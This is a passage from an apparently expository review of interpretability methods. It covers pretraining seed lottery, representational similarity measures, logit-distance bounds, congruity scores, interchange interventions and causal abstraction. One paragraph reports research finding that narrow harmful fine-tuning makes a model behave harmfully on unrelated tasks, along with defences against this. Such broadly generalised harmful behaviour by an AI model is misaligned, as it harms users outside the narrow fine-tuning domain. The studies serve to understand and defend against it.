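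Models with nearly the same pretraining loss can generalise differently after fine-tuning, depending on their pretraining seed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed the two groups.

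The final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. On new examples of the familiar kind, the median accuracy was 89 per cent, and models that failed the mixed test did as well as those that passed. Repeating the fine-tuning with 14 seeds changed the results much less than changing the pretraining seed did, except for models near the borderline. Yang and Park also could not trace success to lucky starting weights or a lucky data order. When they combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another, the original scores did not predict how well either would do.

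They also tested whether the internal representation caused the difference. They trained two poor models to match the activations of one of the best models at one layer, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed test rose to 28 and 27 per cent. Training them to match the good model's output probabilities instead brought their answers closer to that model's but left accuracy at about 7 per cent. This is strong evidence that the models differed internally in a way that their agreement on familiar text did not reveal. The same kind of transfer also raised a 160-million-weight language model's accuracy on two-step questions from 25.6 to 40.3 per cent, so the effect is not confined to maps.

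Repeated pretraining is expensive, and none of these experiments uses models close to the size of current commercial ones. The experiments show that pretraining often reduces disagreement, but not that it eliminates it.

### How training choices select a solution

Architecture limits which solutions are available. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, one-layer transformers added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but failed on longer ones, however wide the layer was. More depth made a solution that works for longer numbers possible, but did not guarantee success.

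How a network learns a task also matters. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to simulate simple automata, machines that update a state after each input. Most of the automata were counters that add each number to a running total and keep the remainder after division by n. Transformers learned the task easily when they wrote out every intermediate state, but failed when trained to give the final state directly. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore started training with the written steps and gradually removed them.

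Many of the resulting networks gave the correct final state on more than 95 per cent of sequences in the standard test, which uses new sequences drawn like the training ones. Far fewer did so on sequences whose numbers had unusually high or low totals. Networks that still wrote out the steps had also learned the task by the standard test, but their procedure carried over reliably, and they did nearly as well on the unusual sequences as on familiar ones.

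Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, examined how the learning rule affects which solution networks learn. They trained networks on addition modulo 31, using 60 per cent of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. The networks fitted the training pairs under every rule, but some rules led to the general method and others only to memorisation, with test accuracy near zero. One of the rules that led to memorisation uses only the signs of the gradient, like the rule in the linear example.

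The proposed explanation involves the deep-network version of the null space, the directions in which small changes to the weights leave the training outputs unchanged. Weight decay normally shrinks the weights in these directions, but a learning signal that is not a true gradient can keep them large. At the end of training, the norm of the weights' component in these directions averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the rules that generalised, and was between 26 and 135 for those that memorised. This supports the explanation only for differences between rules, because the norm did not predict which runs of a single rule would generalise.

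Among the learning rules that generalised, the choice of rule changed the circuit's size but not its algorithm. A network trained in the ordinary way with Adam, a widely used optimiser, used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in its first hidden layer. When Sager and colleagues gave every unit a learning signal of equal size, the figure rose to 254. Both networks placed numbers on circles and combined their angles, and their test accuracies were similar, at 99.8 and 97.6 per cent.

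Fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful data poses a similar selection problem. If every training example is a harmful answer about one subject, the rules "give harmful answers on this subject" and "give harmful answers" fit the data equally well, but they differ on other subjects. Gulati and Raval (2026) found in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* that training on narrow harmful data made Gemma3-4B, a model that handles text and images, behave harmfully on unrelated tasks. The effect was substantial even when only 10 per cent of the training data was harmful.

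The effect also grew with the rank of the fine-tuning, which limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in. At the highest rank reported, the misalignment score was 71 on tests with images and 41 on text alone. Models thus often learn something broader than the narrow rule from the fine-tuning data, but these results don't explain why.

If the training data fit more than one solution, a developer can add a constraint. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares four such constraints during fine-tuning, including a penalty for moving away from a safe model's output probabilities and another for changing its internal features. Mixing in general instruction examples, selected by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them, worked best overall. In the linear example, this would be like adding a training input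 off the line x1 = x2, which would separate solutions that the old inputs could not distinguish.

The random seed still matters after all these choices are fixed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that identical fine-tuning of a one-billion-weight Llama model could produce a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made every model in the experiment more harmful than its original, but the procedure alone did not determine how much more.

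### When a difference in mechanism affects behaviour

Different mechanisms can agree on familiar inputs and diverge on new ones. Networks A and B diverge this way on exclusive-or, and the transformers that write out an automaton's states diverge this way from those that have learned to skip them. Evidence from new inputs is most useful in such cases, provided that the tests include inputs on which the mechanisms differ.

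Different mechanisms can also agree on every input, as the two networks for max(a, b) do, or on every input in their task, as Clock and Pizza networks can. Two models may differ only on inputs that never occur. In the linear example, the models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) will always give the same output if every input they receive has two equal coordinates.

Two networks can follow the same algorithm and still diverge on new inputs, because part of their computation may work on familiar inputs and fail on others. Suppose two networks decide whether a sequence of 25 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Both count the ones and then pass the total through a layer that has learned which totals are odd. If each digit in the training sequences is equally likely to be zero or one, 99.6 per cent of those sequences have a total between 6 and 19, so training rarely includes other totals.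 If each digit in the new sequences has a 90 per cent chance of being one, 97 per cent of them have a total of at least 20. Both networks may still count the ones correctly, but one may classify the totals correctly while the other does not.

Tsilivis and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the failures in their experiments. A network that skips the intermediate states must find the remainder of a sum of many numbers in one step, and they suspect that its ordinary layers do not learn this step robustly from typical sequences. They did not isolate the step in the trained networks, so this remains a hypothesis. But they proved that a simplified transformer trained by the same gradual method gives the right answer on every input when the step that finds whether the sum is odd or even is built in correctly from the start. They attribute the difference mainly to that fixed step, although the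 simplified model also has a different kind of attention and a simpler task.

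## Do similar internal representations show a shared mechanism?

Yang and Park's models agreed on familiar inputs but represented cities differently, and the difference affected their answers on new inputs. Comparing representations can therefore reveal differences that are not visible in the outputs. A high similarity score is harder to interpret because every comparison method ignores some differences between activations, and two networks may differ in those ways.

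### Four methods applied to one pair of networks

The exclusive-or networks A (with hidden units h1 and h2) and B (with g1 and g2) give the same outputs on the four binary inputs, but the measured similarity of their hidden layers on those inputs depends heavily on the comparison method.

Linear regression predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units. The score, R², is the share of variance in the activations that the prediction explains. A's units explain 33 per cent of the variance in B's, but B's explain only 9 per cent of the variance in A's.

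Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the networks symmetrically. It finds the weighted sum of units in each network that makes the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For A and B the first correlation is 1 and the second is 0, so the mean is 0.5. The perfectly correlated sums are h1 − 2·h2 in A and g1 + g2 in B, which both equal the answer. Any two networks that give the same answers and read them linearly from the layer must have such a pair, however they compute the answers.

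Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether inputs that are close together in one representation are also close together in the other. Let X contain one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y contain the other's. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of XᵀY multiplies the activations of one unit from each network and adds up the products over all the inputs. The centred activations of A and B are:

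| Input (a, b) | h1 | h2 | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

For h1 and g1, the products add up to 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The four entries of XᵀY are 0, 0, −0.25 and −0.25, and their squares add up to 0.125. Since ‖XᵀX‖ is 2.56 and ‖YᵀY‖ is 1.12, CKA is 0.125 / (2.56 × 1.12), or about 0.04.

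Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers feed the output of one network's front layers into the back layers of the other through a simple connecting layer, usually linear, and train only that layer. A connecting layer from A's front to B's back can set g1 to h1 − 2·h2 and g2 to zero. B's last step adds g1 and g2, so the stitched network gets all four inputs right.

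| Method | Differences it ignores | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear change to the predicting network's activations, and anything extra they contain | 0.33 from A to B, 0.09 from B to A |
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear change to either network's activations | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections and multiplying all of a network's activations by one number | 0.04 |
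| Stitching | Anything the back of the second network can do without | 100% accuracy |

Researchers disagree about which differences a similarity measure should ignore. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, favour ignoring linear changes that leave a model's output probabilities the same. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced the CKA measure, argue for ignoring rotations but not unequal scaling, partly because the relative sizes of activations can matter to the task.

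### How scores and stitching mislead

One network's representation can predict another's well just because it contains a lot of information. A layer with a separate unit for each of the four binary inputs would predict the activations of both A and B perfectly, since a weighted sum of those units can take any value on each input. The same happens whenever a layer has at least as many independent units as there are inputs. Researchers therefore have to restrict the regression or test it on inputs they did not use to fit it.

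CKA gives more weight to units whose activations vary more. Suppose two networks share one unit, and each also has a second unit that is unrelated to anything in the other network and has a tenth of the shared unit's standard deviation. Their CKA is 0.9999, even if each network's output depends only on its second unit. Mean CCA is 0.5 because it weights both directions equally, but this also means it can give a direction that is only noise as much weight as one that determines the output.

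CKA can also fall below 1 when nothing of substance has changed. Scaling g1 by 100 is only a weight symmetry, but the CKA between B and the rescaled copy is 0.75.

Stitching has the opposite weakness. No function of A's hidden activations can reproduce B's, but the stitched network still works because the connecting layer passes on the answer A has already computed. At (0.5, 0.5), the stitched network outputs 1, as A does, while B outputs 0. Its success shows that A's front has done the non-linear part of the computation, because connecting the raw inputs to B's back through the same kind of layer would fail. But it doesn't show that B does that part in the same way.

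A failed stitch can be equally ambiguous, as with the two networks for max(a, b). Connecting only the hidden unit of a + ReLU(b − a) to the later part of b + ReLU(a − b) fails because that unit is zero whenever a is larger, which is when the second network needs the difference. If the connecting layer also receives a and b, which bypass the hidden unit in both networks, it can compute the missing activation exactly. Transformers have similar bypasses around every layer, so a stitching result depends on where the researcher cuts the network.

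### One function, many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks simple enough to describe every set of weights that solves a task. In these networks a matrix W1 turns the input x into the hidden representation h = W1·x, and a second matrix W2 turns h into the output, with no ReLU in between. If Q is any invertible matrix, then Q⁻¹·Q changes nothing, so

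W2·W1·x = W2·Q⁻¹·Q·W1·x = (W2·Q⁻¹)·(Q·W1)·x.

If a linear network has hidden representation h = W1·x and output W2·h, then for any invertible matrix Q, a network with weights Q·W1 and W2·Q⁻¹ gives the same output for every input, but its hidden representation is Q·h. For example, a network can compute a + b by keeping (a, b) in its hidden layer and giving both units a readout weight of 1. One choice of Q produces a second network with hidden layer (a + b, b) and readout weights 1 and 0. The first network adds its inputs in the readout, while the second adds them in the hidden layer. The dot product between the hidden representations of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second.

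Networks with identical internal representations can also compute different functions. If two networks both have the hidden layer (a, b), their hidden layers get a perfect score on every measure of representational similarity, even if one network outputs a + b and the other a − b.

CCA is unaffected by Q, but solutions can also differ in other ways. Braun and colleagues show that a hidden layer with spare units can contain information irrelevant to the task, provided the readout ignores or cancels it. They used this freedom to find a network that solves a classification task perfectly while its hidden representations of the items trace the outline of an elephant. In a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, they rearranged the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image.

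To see how this affects similarity scores, they moved networks at random among the solutions to a task, then compared networks that computed the same function with networks that computed different ones. R² was slightly higher on average when the function was the same, but it mattered more whether the hidden layers contained irrelevant information. A network with a lot of irrelevant information predicted others well even if they computed a different function, while a network without it was bad at predicting one that had it, even if both computed the same function.

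Braun and colleagues also tested representational similarity analysis, a method popular in neuroscience. It measures how similar one network's representations of each pair of inputs are, then correlates these similarities with the other network's. When either network contained irrelevant information, the correlation fluctuated unpredictably during the walk, even though the functions stayed fixed.

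### Why noise in the weights restricts the choice

If solutions are so varied, it is surprising that separately trained networks often have similar representations. One possible reason is that some solutions tolerate disturbances to their weights better than others. Suppose random errors E1 and E2 affect the two weight matrices. The output becomes

(W2 + E2)·(W1 + E1)·x = W2·W1·x + W2·E1·x + E2·W1·x + E2·E1·x.

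The second term grows with the readout weights, the third grows with the hidden activations, and the fourth depends on neither. If the noise is scaled so that weights and activations count equally, the expected damage therefore depends on the sum of the squared readout weights and the squared activations. The table gives this sum for four networks that compute a + b, on the training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1).

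| Hidden layer | Readout weights | Activations + readout |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 and 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| (a + b, b) | 1 and 0 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| (a + b, 0) | 1 and 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| (0.84·(a + b), 0) | 1.19 and 0 | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 |

The last row is the minimum. To reach it, a network has to drop everything except the sum, and it has to balance the sizes of the activations and the readout weights. It can still rotate its hidden layer, because rotation preserves lengths. Rotation also preserves the dot products between the inputs' hidden representations, so all the most robust networks represent the inputs with the same pattern of similarities.

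Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because the error it causes depends only on the product W2·W1, which is the same in every row. Error on new data also depends only on this product, so good generalisation does not restrict the hidden layer in these networks.

ReLU networks behaved similarly in a test on handwritten digits. Braun and colleagues took eight trained networks and added idle units, duplicated existing units or rescaled units, without changing the function each network computed. Adding noise to the weights then increased the error faster in the altered networks than in the originals, though duplication had a smaller effect because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

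This makes robustness a plausible explanation for similar representations, but the analysis covers which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. Weight decay might have a similar effect to noise, because it also favours small weights. The solutions with the smallest weights have a fixed pattern of similarities too, but it can differ from the pattern that resists noise best. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore have a similarity score below 1 if one has the smallest weights and the other resists noise best.

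### When close outputs guarantee similar representations

Language models and many classifiers turn the input x into a vector f(x) and have another vector g(y) for each possible answer y. The dot product of the two is the answer's logit, which the model converts into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all answers. Suppose two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input. If the vectors have the same number of coordinates in both models and vary in every direction, which requires more answers than coordinates, then the two models' vectors f(x) must be related by an invertible linear transformation. This is because the probabilities determine the differences between logits, which provide enough linear equations to determine f(x) once the answer vectors are known.

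Real models never agree exactly. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their representations are far from linearly related. In their construction, each answer's vector points in its own direction, and the inputs with that answer form a cluster around it. A second model has the same clusters in a different order. As the answer vectors get longer, both models assign nearly all probability to the same answer for each input, so the divergence shrinks, but the clusters do not move. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never exceeded 0.001.

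They found something similar in two image classifiers that differed only by retraining. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses, and the mean CCA between their representations was 0.55. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between their predicted probabilities was above 1.1. The pair is therefore an example of different representations with equal performance, not with nearly identical probabilities. The classifiers also had to represent each image with two coordinates, which leaves little room to arrange ten clusters.

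The proof works because KL divergence gives almost no weight to very unlikely answers. Suppose that, for an image of a cat, one model gives "dog" a probability of 0.001 and "ship" 0.000001, and another model swaps the two. The divergence is 0.007. If both probabilities become a thousand times smaller, the divergence falls to 0.000007, although one model still gives "dog" 1,000 times the probability of "ship" and the other does the reverse.

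Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, measure the difference between logits instead. After shifting each model's logits so that they average zero, they square the differences for all answers, add them up and average over the inputs. For the cat, the squared distance d² is 95 in both cases, because it depends on the ratios between probabilities and not on their size. A small logit distance does guarantee similar representations:

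mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (m·μ),

where m is the number of coordinates in f(x) and μ is the variance of one model's logits in the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. With m = 10, μ = 2 and d² = 1, mean CCA must be at least 0.95. If μ is only 0.05, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing.

KL divergence can also provide a guarantee, but only if no probability falls below some minimum τ. Then d² is at most 4·(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. If the least likely answer has a probability of one in a million, this factor is about 760 million, so the divergence would have to be around 10⁻⁹ to keep d² below 1.

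The choice of measure matters in distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained students to minimise either KL divergence or squared logit distance. One experiment used images from 100 everyday classes (CIFAR-100), and another used synthetic pictures of birds (SUB), each labelled with a species and an attribute such as the colour of the crest. The last column shows how accurately a linear classifier could predict the attribute from the student's representation, compared with 3 per cent for guessing.

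| Data | Student minimised | Accuracy on class | Mean CCA with teacher | Accuracy on attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.515 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit distance | 49.3% | 0.763 | – |
| SUB | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
| SUB | Logit distance | 92% | 0.99 | 72% |

The bird teacher scored 91 per cent on species and 92 per cent on attributes. Both kinds of student recognised species about as well as the teacher, but only those that matched its logits kept most of the information about attributes. This is good evidence that networks with similar accuracy can have very different representations. It is weaker evidence about KL divergence, because the students that matched logits were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence on the bird pictures. The other students may have been less well trained. One drawback of matching logits is that a student may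 copy the teacher's noise about unlikely answers.

The bound applies only to the last representation before the output. Similarity there is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the bound implies that models with close logits will have similar last representations. Two models could reach the same logits through quite different earlier layers and still have a similarity score close to 1.

### Comparing families of variants

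A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the representations of two networks with the same mechanism would differ. Sun and Toneva address this by creating a family of variants for each model and testing whether the two families can be distinguished by their representations. Their method does not require knowing which algorithm either model uses.

1. Find components, such as attention heads, that do not affect the model's behaviour on the task.
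2. Alter those components to produce variants. Whatever algorithm the original uses, its variants should use too.
3. Draw two variants from each family. Check whether a variant of the first model is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of the second model, then make the same check starting from the second model.
4. Repeat, and let s be the average number of checks per round, from 0 to 2, in which the sibling was at least as close.

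The score, called congruity, is 1 − |s − 1|. If the two families are thoroughly mixed, each check is equally likely to go either way, so s and the score are both about 1. If siblings are always closer, s is 2 and the score is 0. The distance between representations is the error left after the best linear prediction of each from the other.

They first tested the method on the 100 variants of each of their six hand-built list-checking procedures, four of which sort the list and two of which count. Congruity was high between variants of the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. The score therefore distinguished individual procedures as well as the two broader types.

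The second test used language models and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, and that models of different sizes in the Pythia family share a different circuit. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of the attention heads outside the circuit with those the heads would produce if the two names were swapped. They then compared representations on 200 sentences.

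Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. The largest Pythia model, with 2.8 billion weights, matched the one with 160 million, which suggests that researchers could study the small model to understand the large one on this task. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium had an unusually high score for models from different families, as did Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that the heads that copy names to the output may be similar, but they did not test this.

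These results are encouraging, but the two tests support each other less than they seem to, because their variants were made differently. For the hand-built models, Sun and Toneva trained new, randomly initialised networks of two to six layers so that replacing their internal activations had the same effects as in the original. All the variants of one hand-built model therefore learned from the same template, which could make their representations similar for reasons other than a shared algorithm. The success of the first test also does not show that altering idle heads, as in the second, produces a representative family of variants.

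The scores depend on how widely the variants scatter. If the alterations hardly change the representations, siblings will always be closest, and even two models with the same algorithm will score near 0. If the alterations change the representations a lot, different algorithms may look alike. Unequal scatter can also distort the score, because the formula adds the two checks before comparing the sum with 1. Suppose one model's variants are all within 0.1 of each other, while the other's are 14 apart but only 10 from the first group. Siblings are then always closer in the first family and never in the second, so s is 1 and congruity is perfect, even though the two families are clearly distinct.

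Idle components can also be hard to identify. Two heads that do the same job can each look unimportant, because when one is altered the other takes over, but altering both changes the mechanism. Sun and Toneva say that the level at which their method compares two models depends wholly on which alterations are chosen, so a high score shows a shared mechanism only at that level.

Their theorems connecting representations to algorithms assume that a linear function of each layer can approximate the output, and that a linear function of the output can approximate each layer. Network A does not fit the second assumption. It outputs 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but its hidden activations for those inputs are (0, 0) and (2, 1), which are 2.24 apart. Any reconstruction from the output is therefore off by at least 1.12 for one of them, more than the whole range of the output. The theorem for inferring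 different algorithms from different representations subtracts such errors from the measured distance, so it is informative only when the errors are small.

The same score can also mean different things in different experiments. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with the same model identifying parts of speech, congruity was 0.48 across all tokens, well above the 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they expected to depend mainly on grammar. Since both sides use the same network, comparing these scores with the overall figure is more informative here than the scores alone.

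The language-model test also confounds circuit with model family. The GPT-2 models share their training data and design, and so do the Pythia models, but the two families differ in both. Differences in data or design could therefore produce the gap between the cross-family score of 0.13 and the within-family scores. A stronger test would use two models from one family that are known to solve the task with different circuits, or two from different families that are known to use the same circuit.

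## Can experiments inside a network tell two mechanisms apart?

Comparing activations shows what a layer contains, but not how the rest of the network uses it. A researcher can test this by changing an activation while the network is running and seeing how the output changes. It is often most useful to replace the activation with one that the same network produced for a different input.

### Swapping one unit in networks A and B

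An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a donor. The researcher runs the network on the donor and records the activations of one or more units, then runs it on the base, replacing those units' activations with the recorded ones.

Swapping the value of one hidden unit can distinguish the exclusive-or networks A, with y = h1 − 2·h2, and B, with y = g1 + g2. Each network runs on the base input (1, 0), but its first hidden unit is given the value it has on the donor input (0, 1). In A, h1 is 1 on both inputs, so the output stays at 1. In B, g1 is 1 on the base and 0 on the donor, and g2 is 0 on the base, so the output falls from 1 to 0.

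Suppose the first unit of each network carries the sum a + b. The sum is 1 on both inputs, so replacing the unit's value on one input with its value on the other should not change the output, whatever the network does with the sum afterwards. B's output changed, so B's first unit does not carry the sum.

A passes, but it would also pass if h1 only recorded whether at least one input is 1. The donor (1, 1) can separate these two hypotheses because its inputs sum to 2. The table shows all four donors with the base (1, 0), where h2 is zero.

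| Donor | Predicted output if the first unit carries a + b | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A matches every prediction. If h1 recorded only "at least one", the last output would be 1 instead of 2. Counting any output above 0.5 as yes would hide this difference. The last swap also puts A in a state, h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, that none of the four binary inputs produces. Interventions often do this, and a network's response to a state it never normally enters may reveal little about how it normally works.

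### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction extends this test from one unit to a whole algorithm. Geiger and colleagues (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023) present it as a common language for explaining neural networks, and note that researchers have also used it to analyse weather patterns and human brains.

The algorithm is written as a set of variables, each calculated from the inputs or from other variables. For A, the variables could be the sum s = a + b, the excess c (the amount by which a + b exceeds 1) and the output y = s − 2c. An alignment then assigns each variable to a part of the network, here s to h1 and c to h2. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions always have matching results:

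network(base, with the part's value from the donor) = algorithm(base, with the variable's value from the donor).

This holds for A on all 16 pairs of binary inputs, whether one swaps s, c or both. A perfect match is rare in larger networks, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The test can also distinguish algorithms that calculate the same quantities but connect them differently. Suppose the algorithm calculated c from s instead of directly from the inputs. Replacing s would then change c too. With the base (1, 0) and the donor (1, 1), s would become 2, c would become 1, and the algorithm would output 0. A outputs 2, so this version does not describe how A works, even though it gives the same outputs as A when nothing is replaced.

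*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. Constructive causal abstraction, a stricter notion, therefore divides the network's units into separate blocks, one for each variable and one for units that play no part. Even then, several alignments can exist for the same network and algorithm, as Sun and Toneva note.

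If one algorithm is a causal abstraction of two networks, they share a mechanism at that algorithm's level of description. To show that they differ at that level, one has to rule out every alignment between the algorithm and one of the networks. This is easy for B, because its hidden layer has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and so cannot encode the sum. In a large network, a failed search for an alignment is weaker evidence, because a better alignment may exist.

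Alignments are hard to find partly because a variable may be spread over several units. A network might have the units u = s + c and v = s − c, where s is the sum and c is the excess. The base (1, 0) gives u = 1 and v = 1, and the donor (1, 1) gives u = 3 and v = 1. Replacing only the base's u with the donor's would change both the sum and the excess. To change only the sum, we can convert the base's activations to s = 1 and c = 0, replace s with the donor's value of 2, and convert back to get u = 2 and v = 2.

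Distributed alignment search automates this. It uses gradient descent to learn a change of coordinates (an alignment map) in which swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The map is usually a rotation.

### One network, many explanations

Interventions can rule out an explanation and still leave more than one possible. For example, placing A and B side by side in one network, with the output h1 − 2·h2 + g1 + g2 and anything above 0.5 read as yes, gives correct answers for all four binary inputs. We can look for circuits in this network by keeping some of its four hidden units and setting the others to zero. Six of the 16 possible selections still give the right answers.

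The two smallest are A's pair of units and B's pair, which do not overlap, and no unit belongs to all six. Whether a unit seems necessary depends on which others are missing. Removing h2 alone makes the network answer (1, 1) incorrectly, but removing both h1 and h2 causes no errors. If one research team found A's pair and another found B's, they could conclude that they had studied different mechanisms, even though they had studied the same network.

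An interchange intervention is more informative here. Swapping h1 and h2 together transfers the donor's answer when the donor's is yes and the base's is no, but not in the reverse case, because B's units still produce a yes. Swapping g1 and g2 gives the same result. Neither pair controls the answer alone, so the network uses both.

Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that several circuits in one network can reproduce the same mapping from inputs to outputs. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines when this happens in small networks trained on Boolean tasks, whose inputs and outputs are true or false. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections correlated only weakly with whether its circuit was unique. The complexity of the task was a much better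 predictor.

There is some evidence of the same problem in large language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports circuits that perform a task well but share very little structure, across many common benchmarks and the main search methods. It also describes a working subnetwork with only three connections, none of which is indispensable. Two models can therefore appear to use different circuits only because the search returned different circuits from similar sets of working ones. A fair comparison requires running the search several times on each model and checking whether the circuits differ more between models than within one.

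Interventions seem to narrow the choice in at least some cases. A series of blog posts examined circuits in tiny networks trained on logic gates. In *poking and editing the circuits*, inputs and outputs were not enough to tell which of the two leading explanations was better, but *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that interventions helped to distinguish them.

Even a single circuit can have several interpretations. On binary inputs, h2 in network A equals three quantities: the amount by which a + b exceeds 1, the product a·b, and the smaller of a and b. Swaps that use only binary donors therefore can't distinguish them. A swap that uses the donor (0.5, 0.5) can, because the three values there are 0, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. As with behavioural tests, what experiments inside a network can distinguish depends on the choice of inputs.

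### When the alignment map does the work

A more basic objection is that, if the alignment map can be any reversible function, it can make a network appear to implement an algorithm unrelated to how the network works.

Consider a network whose hidden layer just copies the inputs a and b, and whose later layers answer yes if the two differ by more than 0.5. Someone claims that the hidden layer contains the variable v, "both inputs are 1", and that the network answers yes if at least one input is 1 and v is false. No unit calculates v, but a suitable map can make the claim pass every test:

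1. The map converts each of the four hidden states to a pair, consisting of the value of v and a serial number that identifies the input.
2. The researcher swaps v. For the base (0, 1) and the donor (1, 1), this gives "v is true" with the serial number of (0, 1), a pair that no input produces.
3. The algorithm's answer for this case is no. The map therefore converts the pair back to a hidden state such as (0.1, 0.1), for which the later layers answer no.
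4. The map treats the other new pairs in the same way. For the base (1, 1) with v set to false, the algorithm's answer is yes, so the map chooses (0.9, 0.1).

Every swap now has the predicted effect, but only because whoever built the map calculated v and looked up the right answer in advance.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map exists for practically any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. Their main assumptions are that each layer preserves all information about the input, as the serial numbers require, and that for every possible output each layer has a state that produces it. If exact matches like these were enough for mechanistic equivalence, all networks that solve a task would be mechanistically equivalent at every level of description. The theorem does not cover A and B on binary inputs, because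 their hidden layers lose some information about the input.

The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible non-linear maps and compared them with rotations. One of their tasks was completing a sentence with the right name, as in Sun and Toneva's comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names.

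They tried to align this algorithm with Pythia language models of four sizes. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, had learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm aligned with models of all four sizes, and the interchange accuracy was 100 per cent even for models whose weights were still random. A random network has learned nothing about names, so the map must have supplied the solution. With rotations, by contrast, the interchange accuracy for the 410-million-weight model rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy on the task did, and came close to perfect only at the end.

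Non-linear maps also hid differences between layers of a network. In a small network that checks whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, rotations found the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third, while non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer. However, their accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for an algorithm that copied the first vector, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was not powerful enough.

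One reply is that a claim about mechanism must restrict which maps are allowed. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the question of whether a system implements an algorithm is closely connected to which operations on the system may count as evidence. Linear maps are the usual choice, but critics disagree about whether they are too permissive or too restrictive. Researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, which a linear search could miss. As of August 2025, however, no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly.

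Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity. Testing maps on new data can reveal some bad ones. One map that Sutter and colleagues tested had low interchange accuracy on names absent from its training data. It also helps to run the same search on an untrained network. If the algorithm fits that network equally well, the fit is not evidence of what training produced.

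### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting the map to linear functions only partly solves the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly uses singular verbs with singular subjects. They add one unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output.

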